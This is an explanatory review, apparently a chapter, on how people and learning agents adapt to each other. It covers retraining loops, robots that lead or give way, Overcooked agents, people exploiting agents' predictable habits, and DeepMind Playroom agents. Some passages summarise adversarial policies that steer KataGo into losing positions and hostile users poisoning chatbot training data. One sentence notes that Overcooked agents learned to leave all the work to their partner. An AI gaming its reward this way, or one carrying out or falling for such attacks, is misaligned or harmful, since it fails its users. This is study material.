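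Developers can sometimes stabilise an unstable loop by changing the agent less each time. In the swinging example, suppose each new version moves only a fifth of the way towards its best response. The agent's pace then goes from 0 to −0.2, −0.3 and −0.35, and approaches the stable value of −0.4. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves a far more general result. Any learning rule whose average regret (its extra loss compared with the best single model in hindsight) shrinks to zero reaches performative stability, however the data depend on the model. Smaller steps don't stabilise the example in which both players keep speeding up. If the agent has a top speed, the pace can settle only there, which may exhaust the person.

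Another remedy is to keep the original recordings in the training data. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) notes that fresh or accumulated real data can stabilise the loop for models trained on their own output. It also does so in the production line example. With slopes of 1.5 and 1, training on half old and half new data reduces the product from 1.5 to 0.75, and the loop settles with the person at 7 and the agent at 4. The agent's best response to a person at 7 would be 7, but it plays 4 because that is the best response to the average of 1 and 7, even though nobody works at that average pace. Human-human demonstrations can therefore stabilise repeated retraining while preventing the agent from fully adapting to its actual partners.

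### How people respond to a machine that adapts

On the production line, the person just responds to the agent's current pace. *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden, 2023) shows that she may do something cleverer if the agent reacts while she is watching. The experiment had three groups of 20 people, recruited online. Each person moved a cursor to keep a black bar as short as possible. The bar's height was a cost that depended on the cursor position $h$ and on a hidden number $m$ chosen by a machine, whose own cost was $c_M = \tfrac12 m^2 + h^2 - hm$.

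If each side takes the other's action as given, the person's best response is $h = m/3 - 2/15$ and the machine's is $m = h$. These lines cross at −0.2, the Nash equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its action alone. The product of the slopes is 1/3, so a retraining loop would settle there. Other outcomes are possible if one side accounts for the other's reactions.

| Outcome | Person's action | Machine's action | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
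|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Person anticipates the machine's reaction | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Each correctly anticipates the other's reaction | 0.276 | 0.373 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Machine steers the person to its own optimum | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

The first group played 14 trials of 40 seconds each, with the machine adapting at seven different speeds. At the slowest setting, the machine stayed at −0.2 and people's typical choices matched the Nash equilibrium. At the fastest, it copied the person almost instantly, so moving the cursor changed both numbers. People settled near 0.2, where their bar was shortest. Their cost was lower than at the slowest setting, while the machine's was the same. The same two best responses therefore led to opposite outcomes depending on how fast the machine adapted, and people had more influence when it adapted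 faster.

With the second group, the machine estimated how people reacted to small changes in its behaviour, then chose its best rule given that estimate. Over ten rounds, both sides' rules moved towards the outcome in which each correctly anticipates the other. The shift was significant for the rules but not for the actions.

The third group played with a machine that learned to steer people's actions. In each trial, it played a fixed multiple of the person's action. It tried two slightly different multiples in successive trials, then moved towards the one that gave it a lower cost, without estimating what people wanted. In theory, if the machine plays 5/11 of the person's action, the person's cost is lowest when she plays 0, which also gives the machine its lowest cost. After ten pairs of 20-second trials, the machine's cost was not significantly different from the lowest possible. But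 the multiples it reached differed from the predicted 5/11, and a test with 20 people can miss a moderate difference in cost, so the results match the theory only approximately.

People in that group still chose well on every trial. They lost out because they optimised under the current rule, which the machine adjusted between trials. Chasnov and colleagues point out that a person could also reason about the machine's learning, although they didn't observe this. Their sessions lasted 10 to 14 minutes, and longer contact may give people more chance to work out what the machine is doing. Sagheb and colleagues found in *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* that a common method of influencing people became less effective over repeated interactions, as people learned to anticipate the robot.

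### Robots that lead or give way

To lead a person, a robot needs to estimate whether the person will follow. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot arm that makes this estimate during the task. Participants used a joystick to direct the arm to one of two bottles. They said beforehand which bottle they wanted first, and the researchers then made the other one worth 11 points and the preferred one worth 10. This imitates a case in which the robot has information its user lacks, such as that one bottle is too heavy.

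When the robot is visibly heading for one bottle and the person wants the other, it assumes she will switch to its goal with some probability $\alpha$, her adaptability. It starts by treating several values of $\alpha$ as equally likely and updates their probabilities after each disagreement. Suppose it considers only 0.25 and 0.75. The person would insist on her own bottle with probability 0.75 under the low value and 0.25 under the high one, so if she insists once, the robot's belief in the low value rises from 50% to 75%. If she insists again, it rises to 90%. The robot loses 0.32 points for each step of disagreement, so about three steps cancel what it could gain by going to the better bottle. It therefore gives way to stubborn people and keeps leading adaptable ones.

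The study compared three groups, 51 people in total, and each person did the task three times. Nine of the 16 people who worked with the robot that estimated adaptability had switched to the better bottle by the final trial. Two of the 17 who worked with a robot that only followed the person's wishes changed goals at any point. A robot that always went to the better bottle scored highest, but people trusted it less than the one that estimated adaptability (p = .010). Trust did not differ significantly between the robot that estimated adaptability and the one that only followed the person's wishes.

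People in both the adapting and obedient groups had heard that the robot "has a mind of its own". This may have made them readier to defer to it, but it doesn't explain the difference between the groups. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017), an overview of the same line of research, reports that mutual adaptation also worked better than one-way adaptation in shared lifting and carrying tasks and when a person and a robot had to move past each other.

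People can adapt to a robot by learning from its failures instead of copying its plan. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues, 2017) studied this with a task in which a person put cups into a bin while a robot fetched bottles. The robot couldn't see a second bin, so it might knock the cups off the table, and it couldn't lift the far bottle if that bottle was full of water. The person knew neither fact. When the robot tried to fetch both bottles, the round scored 0 if she hadn't prepared and 4 if she had moved the second bin and emptied the far bottle. When it fetched only the near bottle, the round scored 1 if she hadn't moved the second bin and 3 if she had.

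One robot's plan assumed that any failure had a 0.9 probability of teaching the person everything. The robot would fetch the near bottle first, which would lose few points, then go for both bottles in the remaining two rounds. Under that assumption, the plan was worth about 8.6 points. But a person who has only seen the bin fall has no reason to empty a bottle. If people learn only about the action they have just seen, the plan is worth 4.6 points, while failing with both bottles at once in the first round is worth about 7.6, because the person then learns what she needs for the remaining rounds.

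In an experiment with 60 participants, robots that made the narrower assumption earned 42% more over three rounds when they had to infer what people had learned, and 52% more when the experimenter asked people and told the robot. When the robot had to infer it, 6 of the 10 people who had seen the robot attempt only the near bottle failed to empty the far one in the next round. So how people adapt depends on which of an agent's weaknesses they see and when, and an agent that hides a weakness at first may do worse later.

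### Agents that adjust during play

Nikolaidis and his colleagues specified by hand how people might adapt, but an agent can also learn to adjust from experience with varied partners. In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019) trained an assistant with a simulated person in a small grid world. The simulated person was told which of two kinds of object to collect, and the assistant had to work this out by watching. Both earned the same reward, so the simulated person also gained by making its goal obvious.

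In a version where the simulated person lost points for every move, they scored 1.2 alone, 2.0 with an assistant that had no memory, and 3.6 with one that remembered the episode so far. With an assistant that knew the goal from the start, they scored 4.0, so memory closed most of the gap between not knowing the goal and knowing it. Woodward and colleagues also report that real users scored significantly higher with an assistant than alone. This is weaker evidence that the assistant adapted to them, because an assistant that didn't adapt could also have raised their scores.

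*CooT* extends the idea across episodes. Its training data come from 36 pairs of artificial Overcooked players. In each pair, one player has a hidden preference, and the other has learned the best response to it. A network receives up to five earlier games from a pair, plus the current situation, and learns to predict what the best-response player would do. It is trained with the same loss as behavioural cloning. At test time, the network starts with no games in memory and adds each game after it ends, while its parameters stay fixed.

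In a ring-shaped kitchen with several recipes, CooT averaged 46 points with unfamiliar artificial partners, compared with 22 for a clone that remembered only the current game and 9 for one without memory. In Asymmetric Advantages, where players can mostly work alone, CooT did no better than the best agent without memory of earlier games. When the researchers suddenly swapped its partner for one with a different preference, CooT took one to six games to reach its usual performance with the new partner.

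CooT's performance improved with up to five remembered games and then declined, which the researchers attribute to old games that no longer reflect how the partner plays. This is likely to matter more with people, who learn about the agent as they play, because CooT's training partners never did. For example, a person who has discovered that the agent gives way in the ring may play quite differently in game six than in game one, making the early games a poor guide to her current play.

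In the study with 36 people, CooT averaged 63.5 points, compared with 53.0 for an agent trained with deliberately varied partners and 51.0 for a clone of the best-response players. Half of the participants chose CooT as the best partner. Participants rated how well it adapted at 3.1, only slightly above the 2.9 for its nearest rival. The averages over eight games don't show how much of CooT's lead came from the agent adjusting to people and how much from people adjusting to it. Comparing CooT with a copy that forgot each game after it ended would help separate the two.

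### What recordings can contain about adaptation

CooT learned to adapt from recordings, although the recorded players were artificial. An agent could not learn this from the production-line recordings, because the human partner's pace never varied. Suppose half of the recorded partners had worked at 0 and half at 0.4, and the person had worked at 1 and 1.2 respectively. The slope of her response would then be $(1.2 - 1)/0.4 = 0.5$, and a developer could calculate the end point of the loop without releasing an agent. This requires random pairing, since otherwise quick people may have chosen quick partners. It also assumes that her response stays linear beyond 0.4 and that people react to a machine's pace as they do to a person's.

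The data also need to include who played with whom, and in what order. The human pairs in CoGrid's Overcooked study improved from game to game, but a developer who shuffles such games and splits them into separate situations loses the evidence of how the pairs improved. The proxies that Carroll and colleagues cloned had no memory, so they could not have used that evidence anyway.

*Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Levine and Dragan, 2023) showed that an agent can learn to influence people from recordings of people playing together. Offline reinforcement learning uses recorded actions and their rewards to find a better policy, without any new interaction during training. It can combine parts of different recordings. For example, in one Overcooked game, a player might leave onions on the counter and the partner might begin to collect them there.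 In another, a partner who already collects onions from the counter might help the pair serve more soup. An agent could learn from the two games that leaving onions on the counter is worthwhile, even if no recorded pair did both. Agents trained this way on human-human data improved the performance of live Overcooked players.

The method can only combine reactions that people showed in the recordings. Recordings of two people clearing a table would not show someone emptying a water bottle so that her partner could lift it, because a human partner can lift a full one.

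## How people take advantage of an agent's predictable behaviour

A person who knows an agent's habits can use them to help the pair, as some Overcooked players did when they kept out of the agent's corner. The person can also exploit the agent, which means using its predictable behaviour for their own ends, against the purpose its developers trained it for.

### One doorway, three aims

Suppose a person and an agent carry boxes from a storeroom to a van, through a doorway only wide enough for one. The developers trained the agent to get all the boxes moved quickly, and it learned to step back whenever someone approaches the doorway. The two arrive at the same moment, and the person walks through without slowing down.

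A worker who carries boxes alongside an agent may go first at a crossing because she expects the agent to step back. This is a helpful workaround if she does it because somebody has to go first and hesitating would waste time. It is curious testing if she wants to see whether the agent steps back every time, even with a heavy box, as when Overcooked players stood in the agent's way to see where it would break. It is exploitation if her employer pays her for each box she carries herself and she makes the agent wait at every crossing to raise her own count, although the total falls.

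A recording of one crossing looks the same whether the person is working around the agent's behaviour, testing it, or exploiting it. Over many crossings, a workaround should raise the total, testing should stop once she knows the answer, and exploitation should continue as long as it benefits her. These signs are not conclusive, because someone who wrongly believes that going first helps will lower the total unintentionally.

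### Why recordings contain few sustained attempts

A person who keeps pushing ahead of a human partner usually stops, because the partner soon notices, complains, stands his ground or refuses to work with her again. Recordings of human pairs therefore contain many first attempts to push ahead but few long series of them.

In a hypothetical set of recordings, people push ahead of their partner 1,000 times. The partner gives way in 90% of the 800 first attempts, 50% of the 150 second attempts and 10% of the 50 later attempts. A cloned agent without memory learns the overall average of 80%, so it gives way as often on the hundredth attempt as on the first. Over ten attempts in a row, the agent gives way 8 times on average, compared with 2.2 times for the human partner.

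Memory helps only partly, because just 50 of the 1,000 examples show how to treat someone who persists. And if the agent starts each episode with no memory of earlier ones, the same person can push ahead once per episode and get the 90% that people grant to a first attempt, until the developers change the policy.

### The value gap and the regret gap

An agent can therefore match the recorded behaviour perfectly and still be easy to exploit. Tang and colleagues, whose learned mediator recommends actions to several players, capture this with two measures. Write $J_i(M)$ for player $i$'s expected total reward when everyone follows the learned mediator $M$, and $J_i(E)$ for the same with the expert mediator $E$. Write $J_i(M,\phi)$ for her reward when she alone departs from the recommendations according to some rule $\phi$. The value gap is

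$$\max_i \big[J_i(E) - J_i(M)\big],$$

the most that any player loses under the learned mediator if everybody obeys it. A mediator's regret is the most that any player can gain by departing from its recommendations,

$$R(M) = \max_i \max_\phi \big[J_i(M,\phi) - J_i(M)\big],$$

and the regret gap is $R(M) - R(E)$.

Suppose a mediator directs two workers, Ana and Ben, on ten trips through the doorway. On each trip, both earn 2 points if they take turns. If one pushes ahead while the other takes turns, the one who pushes earns 3 and the other earns 0. If either blocks the doorway, neither earns anything. The expert mediator tells both to take turns, but if one of them ever pushes ahead, it tells the other to block the doorway on all remaining trips. Nobody pushes ahead in the demonstrations, so they contain no examples of blocking, and the mediator trained on them happens to recommend taking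 turns whatever the workers do.

| Mediator | Ana's points if she obeys | Ana's points with her best departure | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 20 | 21 (pushing on the last trip) | 1 |
| Learned | 20 | 30 (pushing on every trip) | 10 |

The value gap is zero, because both mediators give each worker 20 points when everyone obeys. The regret gap is 9, and with $T$ trips it would be $T-1$. An agent cloned from Ben's demonstrations could have the same weakness. It might keep taking turns while Ana pushed ahead ten times, although Ben would have blocked her from the second trip on.

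Tang and colleagues split a player's gain from departing into three parts:

$$J_i(M,\phi) - J_i(M) = \big[J_i(M,\phi) - J_i(E,\phi)\big] + \big[J_i(E,\phi) - J_i(E)\big] + \big[J_i(E) - J_i(M)\big].$$

If Ana pushes on every trip, she earns 30 points under the learned mediator but only 3 under the expert. The three parts are therefore 27, −17 and 0, which add up to 10. Imitation normally targets the last part, which was already zero. The 27 points come from differences in how the two mediators react after she pushes, which the demonstrations do not show. With only one player, the value gap and the regret gap are equal because nobody else can deviate.

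If the demonstrations include some people taking advantage of their partners, cloning has a guarantee, but only a weak one. The bound on the regret gap is proportional to $1/\beta$, where $\beta$ is the share of time that the expert spends in the rarest situation. If that situation takes up one step in 10,000, the bound contains a factor of 10,000. Tang and colleagues prove that this factor is sometimes unavoidable for cloning, even if the learner also practises in the environment. In theory, they can remove it by giving rare situations more weight in training, or by asking the expert what to recommend after every possible departure, but they leave practical versions to future work. A developer could approximate the second remedy by secretly instructing some of the recorded players to take advantage of their partners.

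### One-time games against copied human choices

In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) tested whether people would take the gains that the theory shows are possible. They ran nine experiments with people recruited online, who each played one game with either a person or an AI agent. The agent was about the simplest human proxy possible. It cooperated at the same rate as people in the same role had when they played each other.

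In their trust game, the first player can end the game at once, giving both players 30 points, or let the second player decide the outcome. The second player then chooses either 70 points each or 100 for herself and none for her partner. Among second players whose partner had trusted them, 75% chose the equal split when the partner was a person and 34% when it was the AI (p < .001). The selfish choice earned them an extra 60 cents. They had not expected the AI to behave worse, since 83% predicted that it would cooperate and 79% predicted that a person would.

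A trusting first player may only be hoping for 70 points, so her choice is not necessarily kind. Karpus and colleagues therefore designed a game of reciprocity with three decisions. At the second, a player can take a risk to help her partner, with no chance of earning more herself. Her partner then either splits four stars equally or keeps them all, with each star worth 50 cents. When their partner had taken this risk, 43% of players shared with a person and 22% with the AI (p = .011). Those who kept everything felt less guilty if their partner had been the AI.

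In these games the AI cooperated as often as people did, so hardly any of the shift came from poor imitation. The shift came instead from partners treating the same choice differently when a machine made it. However, each person played only once and could not learn the agent's habits. The second player in the trust game knew her partner's move before making her own.

It is also debatable whether taking points from a machine wrongs anyone. Karpus and colleagues repeated the trust game with new participants and told half of them that the AI earned money for an institution. People still exploited it. In Fu and colleagues' study, bargainers also kept making low offers when another participant could receive the language model's points, but they may have simply been stingy rather than taking advantage of the model's habits.

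Japanese players seem less willing than Americans to exploit machines. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, 56% of Japanese second players in the trust game chose the equal split with the AI and 66% with a person, a difference that was not significant. Players in Japan who had exploited the AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 in the United States. Players were told that the AI was a system under development. Although the paper appeared in 2025, its American data come from the 2021 experiments and its Japanese data from the summer of 2021, before ChatGPT, so people who now use chatbots every day may behave differently.

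### Repeated wins against agents trained without recordings

The best-known evidence of people learning an agent's habits over repeated play comes from competitive games. OpenAI Five controls a whole team of five characters in the video game Dota 2. According to OpenAI, its agents started from random parameters and did not learn from human replays. PCGamesInsider.biz's *Over 99 per cent of players couldn't beat OpenAI's Dota 2 bot* reports that OpenAI let the public play against it for a long weekend in April 2019, partly to look for exploits.

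OpenAI's Dota 2 system won 7,215 competitive games and lost 42, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019). People needed 459 games to get their first win, according to the news site GamesBeat. One team won ten games and three others each won three in a row, so these four teams account for at least 19 of the 42 losses. According to ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2*, the team with ten wins stuck to one strategy, split-pushing. Split-pushing means advancing in different parts of the map at once instead of fighting as a group.

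A streak of ten wins would be practically impossible if every team had the average 0.6% chance of winning each game. But the streak doesn't show whether the team had found a weakness in the agent or was just very good. To find out, we would need to see the same team play differently, or weaker teams copy its strategy.

OpenAI reports that at a public event in 2018, a human team had already beaten an earlier version in the third game, after the audience deliberately picked characters that would handicap the system. In effect, the audience caused a state shift by putting the agents in a situation that suited them badly.

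Evidence from the board game Go separates skill from exploitation much better. KataGo is a Go program that learned by self-play and plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo, and it won more than 97% of their games with KataGo at superhuman settings. The second program wins by steering KataGo into a kind of position that KataGo misjudges rather than by playing Go well, since it loses to amateurs. KataGo typically estimates its own chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses a large group of stones.

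One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the program's games and learned to do the same without a computer's help. He won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving it nine free stones at the start, a head start with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other people have since used the method to beat several more Go programs. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before, though enthusiasts and professionals had played against KataGo for years. Some people may therefore find it easy to exploit a weakness once a machine has found it, even if it is very hard for people to discover themselves.

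KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. The attacking program then lost all 50 test games against one of the retrained versions. But after further training, it won 47% of 400 games with a slightly different form of the attack, even when KataGo searched more deeply. Training on examples of one attack protects against that attack better than against its variants, and the same is likely true of training on recordings.

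Dota 2 and Go are both zero-sum games, and neither agent learned from recordings of people. Self-play gives an agent extensive practice against an opponent trying to beat it. Recordings of cooperative pairs don't provide that practice, so an agent cloned from them may well be easier to exploit, though this is still an inference. The agent in the experiments by Karpus and colleagues did copy people, but no participant encountered it more than once. A direct test would have people play many rounds with a cloned agent and pay them more if they exploited its habits.

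### Hostile users in chatbot training data

Retraining an agent on live use makes it predictable in another way, because users know that it will learn from them. Some users of Microsoft's chatbot Tay deliberately tried to teach it bad behaviour. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, studied conversations between the public and Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3. Crowdworkers judged 31% of the users' messages to be of poor quality, for instance because they were off topic or made no sense. They judged 42% of these, or about 13% of all messages, to be rude or inappropriate. Not every rude message is an attempt to corrupt the training data. The paper also gives no matching figure for conversations between people, so it does not show how much ruder people are to a chatbot.

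To measure the possible damage, Ju and colleagues trained a small model to tell safe messages from unsafe ones, using 200 messages labelled by simulated users. With only honest users, its error rate was 4%. When half of the users were hostile and gave the wrong label 80% of the time, the error rate rose to 31%. The best filter, which took all of a user's messages into account, reduced it to 12%. Assuming that half of users are hostile is pessimistic, given that only 13% of messages in the real conversations were rude.

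Some simulated users submitted only subtly unsafe messages and labelled all of them safe. This raised the error rate to 21%, and none of the filters lowered it. Ju and colleagues suggest that the filters failed partly because the training data contain no subtly unsafe messages with the correct label. A cloned agent whose recordings contain no example of the right reply faces a similar problem with a partner who keeps pushing ahead.

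### When both sides share a goal

Such exploitation may matter little for an agent that helps a person with her own task, because both want the same result and she gains nothing by making the agent fail. Karpus and colleagues' experiments partly support this. In the stag hunt, where betraying a partner who cooperates lowers one's own earnings, 86% of people cooperated with a person and 80% with the AI, not a significant difference. First players in the trust game, who could not profit from a partner's kindness, trusted the AI about as often as a person (78% and 74%).

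Two people may both want to avoid a deadlock but each want the other to give way, as in the game of chicken. Two players get 70 points each if both give way and nothing if neither does. If only one gives way, that player gets 20 and the other gets 100. In this game, 69% of people gave way when playing with a person and 56% when playing with the AI.

The evidence is weaker than it looks, however. Karpus and colleagues tested only for lower cooperation with the AI, which gave p = .025. A test for a difference in either direction would give about .05. In their later repeat of the game, people gave way to the AI more often. Karpus and colleagues attribute this partly to less exploitation and partly to greater caution during the pandemic.

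Effort creates the same conflict even if the person and the agent get identical scores. Suppose ten boxes have to reach the van within an hour, and the agent carries whatever the person leaves, up to eight boxes. Each box that arrives is worth 1 point to her, and the effort of carrying a box takes away 0.4 points. She gets 8 points if she carries five boxes and 9.2 if she carries two, and all ten arrive either way. If the boxes are heavier and carrying each one takes away 1.2 points, she does best to carry none, and two boxes are left behind.

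With the light boxes, the team score stays the same when she leaves most of the work to the agent, so the score can't be used to detect this. Whether she is exploiting the agent depends on its purpose. She isn't if the developers built it to spare her effort, but she is if they built it to help her practise or if other people are waiting for its help. The Overcooked agents that started training with a competent proxy had the same incentive to leave the work to their partner, because the reward was based on the number of soups, regardless of who made them. These agents tended to let the proxy earn all the points.

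Regret measures how much a person could gain by doing something unexpected, so a large regret gap does not by itself show exploitation. In the game that Tang and colleagues use for their proof, both players receive the same reward, so whatever one player gains by departing from the advice, the other gains too. To detect exploitation, one also has to measure whether anyone else loses when the person gains.

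Drivers who take advantage of a self-driving car's caution often delay a stranger. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* describes two cars that meet where a broken-down truck narrows the road. Both can pass safely if both slow down, but a driver who is sure that the other will slow down can push through and make the other wait. If a self-driving car always slows down, every driver can be sure that it will, and its passengers are delayed when drivers push through. Ophelia Deroy, the senior researcher on the 2021 experiments, warns in LMU's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* that if nobody lets autonomous cars join the traffic, they will cause traffic jams at the side of the road.

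## 3D instruction-following agents trained on recordings and tested live

DeepMind's Playroom project and its successors show how agents trained on recordings perform with cooperative partners, in settings far more varied than an Overcooked kitchen. The setter, who gives the instructions, has little reason to exploit the solver because she wants the solver to carry them out.

The Interactive Agents Group recorded 610,608 episodes for *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* and kept 61,140 of them out of training. The group describes the recordings as about two years of interaction, apparently counting each player's time separately, since the episodes average 55 seconds and add up to just over one year. Setters typed 320,144 different messages.

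The players were contractors who sat in two separate groups and did not know who their partner was. They swapped roles every 30 minutes and changed partners every hour, so a pair had some time to get used to each other. The agent's memory reset with every episode, so it could not use anything a pair had learned earlier in the hour.

### A reward for returning to familiar situations

Cloning teaches an agent what to do in situations that people reach, but not how to get back to them after a mistake. The group added a reward for this, using a method called generative adversarial imitation learning. A second network, the discriminator, receives the instruction and about one second of what a solver saw, and estimates the probability $D$ that this came from a human episode. At each step the agent receives the reward

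$$r = -\ln(1 - D),$$

and reinforcement learning trains it to collect as much of this reward as possible. The discriminator keeps training too, so it gets better at telling the agent from people as the agent gets better at resembling them.

For a situation $s$, the best possible discriminator would output

$$D(s) = \frac{\pi^*(s)}{\pi^*(s) + \pi_\theta(s)},$$

where $\pi^*(s)$ and $\pi_\theta(s)$ are how often human solvers and the agent are in that situation. If people are in it nine times as often as the agent, $D$ is 0.9 and the reward is 2.3. If both are in it equally often, the reward is 0.69. If the agent is in it nine times as often as people, the reward is only 0.11.

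If the agent is holding a white aeroplane after an instruction about a white robot, its reward is low because human solvers were rarely in this position. The reward rises once the agent is holding the robot, so trial and error can teach it to put the aeroplane down, even if no recorded solver ever had to. But each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by a tenth. At 15 steps per second, a reward one second away counts for only about a fifth of its full value, so the agent will learn a recovery more easily if the small steps along the way already look human.

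In one episode, a trained agent put the white robot on the bed. The reward rose when the agent found the robot and again when it dropped the robot on the bed. The researchers then changed the colour in the instruction to one that no robot in the room had, and recalculated the reward for the same video. Most of the reward disappeared, so the discriminator was responding to whether the actions matched the instruction, not just to smooth movement.

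The discriminator reward worked only in combination with cloning. The group tested this on a simple task, putting a named object on the bed, for which it had 40,498 successful human episodes. An agent trained with the reward alone never improved on its random starting point. An agent trained only by cloning learned to carry things to the bed but apparently picked them at random. Combining the two gave reasonable results. The best agent was also trained to tell whether an instruction belonged to a scene and whether a given coloured object was in view.

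All of the discriminator's human examples come from solvers working with human setters, so the reward contains no information about how people treat an agent. It can still reduce the state shift that the agent's own mistakes cause. But if a live setter clears toys out of the agent's way, the resulting scenes may not resemble the human examples even though the agent has made no mistake.

### Practising with learned and replayed setters

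The solver needed a setter to give it instructions during practice, so the group used a second copy of the same network. Only the solver learned from the discriminator reward. The setter learned from cloning and the extra tasks, so it was a human proxy like the cloned partners in Overcooked.

When the full agent played the setter and named a coloured object, that object was in the room 69% of the time, compared with 87% for people. The human figure is below 100% partly because people used colour words that the checking program didn't know. When the same network played both roles, raters judged both sides successful in 39.58% of episodes.

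Early in training, many of the learned setter's instructions were impossible to carry out, which wasted the solver's practice. The group therefore used setter replay in half of the practice episodes, rebuilding the room from a recorded episode and repeating the human setter's actions step by step while the agent acted freely as solver. This gives the agent real instructions, but from a setter who cannot react. If the agent picks up the wrong toy, the setter still behaves as she did when a human solver picked up the right one.

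The learned setter can react, but it learned to do so from recordings of people interacting with human solvers. Neither kind of practice shows the agent how a person responds to an agent's mistakes.

The group also tested the agents with replayed setters from episodes it had kept out of training. Raters watched roughly 10,000 episodes for each agent and judged whether the solver had done what the setter asked.

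| Training | Solver success with replayed setters |
|---|---|
| Cloning alone | 20.12% |
| Cloning and the two extra tasks | 37.28% |
| The same, with the discriminator reward and learned setter | 46.80% |
| The same, with setter replay (the full agent) | 57.02% |

Human solvers succeeded more than 90% of the time, while agents without vision or without language succeeded less than 5% of the time. The researchers call setter replay helpful but not crucial, yet it added about as much as the discriminator reward and learned setter combined. The group also tested four of the agents with live people, and they ranked in the same order as in the test with replayed setters. The replay test alone might have favoured the full agent, because it had practised with replayed setters.

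### The live test

In the live test, people played the setter as they had in the recordings. They ended each episode when they were satisfied or certain the agent had failed. The group recorded 27,895 of these episodes, and raters judged them afterwards. The full agent succeeded 59.01% of the time, slightly more often than with replayed setters.

The two-point gap is larger than would be expected from chance alone, given the reported margins of error. The researchers suggest that live setters may have reacted to the agent's position, for instance by staying out of its way, as some Overcooked players did.

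The test measured how often the agent succeeded, not what the setters did, so similar success rates with replayed and live setters don't show that people treated the agent much as they had treated human solvers. In an invented example, half of the recorded instructions are easy and half are hard, and the agent carries out 80% of the easy ones and 34% of the hard ones, so it succeeds 57% of the time with replayed setters. Live setters give it easy instructions 70% of the time, but they word all their instructions in unfamiliar ways, which lowers its success rate by 7 percentage points on both kinds. The agent then succeeds 59% of the time, even though the setters have changed both what they ask for and how they ask for it.

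*Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022), a later paper from the same DeepMind team, reports that people give somewhat easier instructions to less competent agents. The team observed this in a different environment with longer episodes, so it may not explain the 2020 result, but it is at least as plausible an explanation as setters stepping aside. Giving less competent agents easier instructions also makes live scores understate the difference between good and bad agents.

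Episodes in the Playroom game were short and usually contained a single instruction, so setters had little opportunity to react to the agent. A setter who saw the agent carry off an aeroplane could end the episode instead of typing "no, the robot". The test would then record one failure, without showing what she would have said next or how the agent would have responded.

The group also excluded two prompts from the replay test because a replayed setter can't cooperate. One involved handing something to the setter, and the other asked for two things in a row. A setter's reactions matter most in these cases. The group doesn't mention excluding these prompts from the live test, so the two scores may cover different tasks.

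Episodes with replayed setters also had a fixed length of two minutes, although raters saw at most one minute after the instruction. Live setters usually ended episodes sooner. An agent that started badly therefore had more time to correct itself in the replay test, which makes the higher live score more surprising.

To find out whether setters behaved differently with the agent, a researcher would have to compare how they acted with it and with human solvers. The group recorded the live episodes, so one could check whether setters typed shorter messages to the agent, stood further away or gave up sooner after the same kind of mistake. The paper reports no such comparison. It also doesn't say what the group told setters about their partner, so even a clear difference might not be due to what setters believed about that partner.

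### Signs of shift in the Playroom results

Other results in the same paper show that the agent's episodes differed from human ones enough to make a classifier less accurate. The group trained the classifier only on human episodes, to predict from a video and an instruction whether raters would judge the solver successful. They measured its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures it recognises, so guessing scores 50%. The classifier scored 82.17% on human episodes and 62.47% on the full agent's.

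The setters in these agent episodes were replayed recordings of humans, so the drop cannot be explained by humans responding differently to the agent. Some of it must come from what the agent did, but some probably comes from how the episodes ended. Human setters stopped the recording soon after the solver succeeded, so success came near the end of the video, while the agent's episodes ran for the full two minutes and success came earlier. The researchers identify this as a difficulty for the classifier, so the drop does not cleanly measure how differently the agent behaved.

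Yet the classifier's estimates of each agent's overall success rate were close to the raters' ($R^2 = 0.923$). This is possible because its errors can cancel out. Suppose an agent succeeds in 60% of episodes, and the classifier correctly labels 70% of successes and 55% of failures, a balanced accuracy of 62.5%. It correctly labels 42% of all episodes as successes and wrongly labels another 18% as successes. Its estimate of the success rate is therefore correct, at 60%, although 36% of its labels are wrong. A developer could use such a classifier to compare agents, but using it to reward individual episodes would be much riskier.

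The group also found that agents trained with the discriminator reward were worse at predicting people's actions in held-out recordings than those trained without it, but succeeded at tasks more often. Prediction loss measures how well an agent predicts people's actions in situations people reached, while success also depends on how the agent acts in situations it has created itself.

This mismatch has another cause besides distribution shift. As *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* points out, the prediction loss weights all actions equally, and most recorded actions do nothing. If a network's probability for the one decisive grab falls from 0.8 to 0.01, its loss rises by 4.4. Raising its average probability for 900 unimportant steps from 0.985 to 0.990 more than offsets this. The network then has a slightly lower loss but hardly ever picks anything up.

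Unfamiliar objects caused much less trouble. The group removed every episode with an orange duck in the room, about 23,000, but kept episodes with other orange objects and ducks of other colours. The resulting agent lifted orange ducks and named their colour almost as well as an agent trained on all the episodes. A cloned agent can therefore handle some unrecorded situations if they combine familiar parts in a new way. This may also help it with a setter who uses familiar words in an unusual order, though the group did not test that.

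### Longer episodes in the Playhouse

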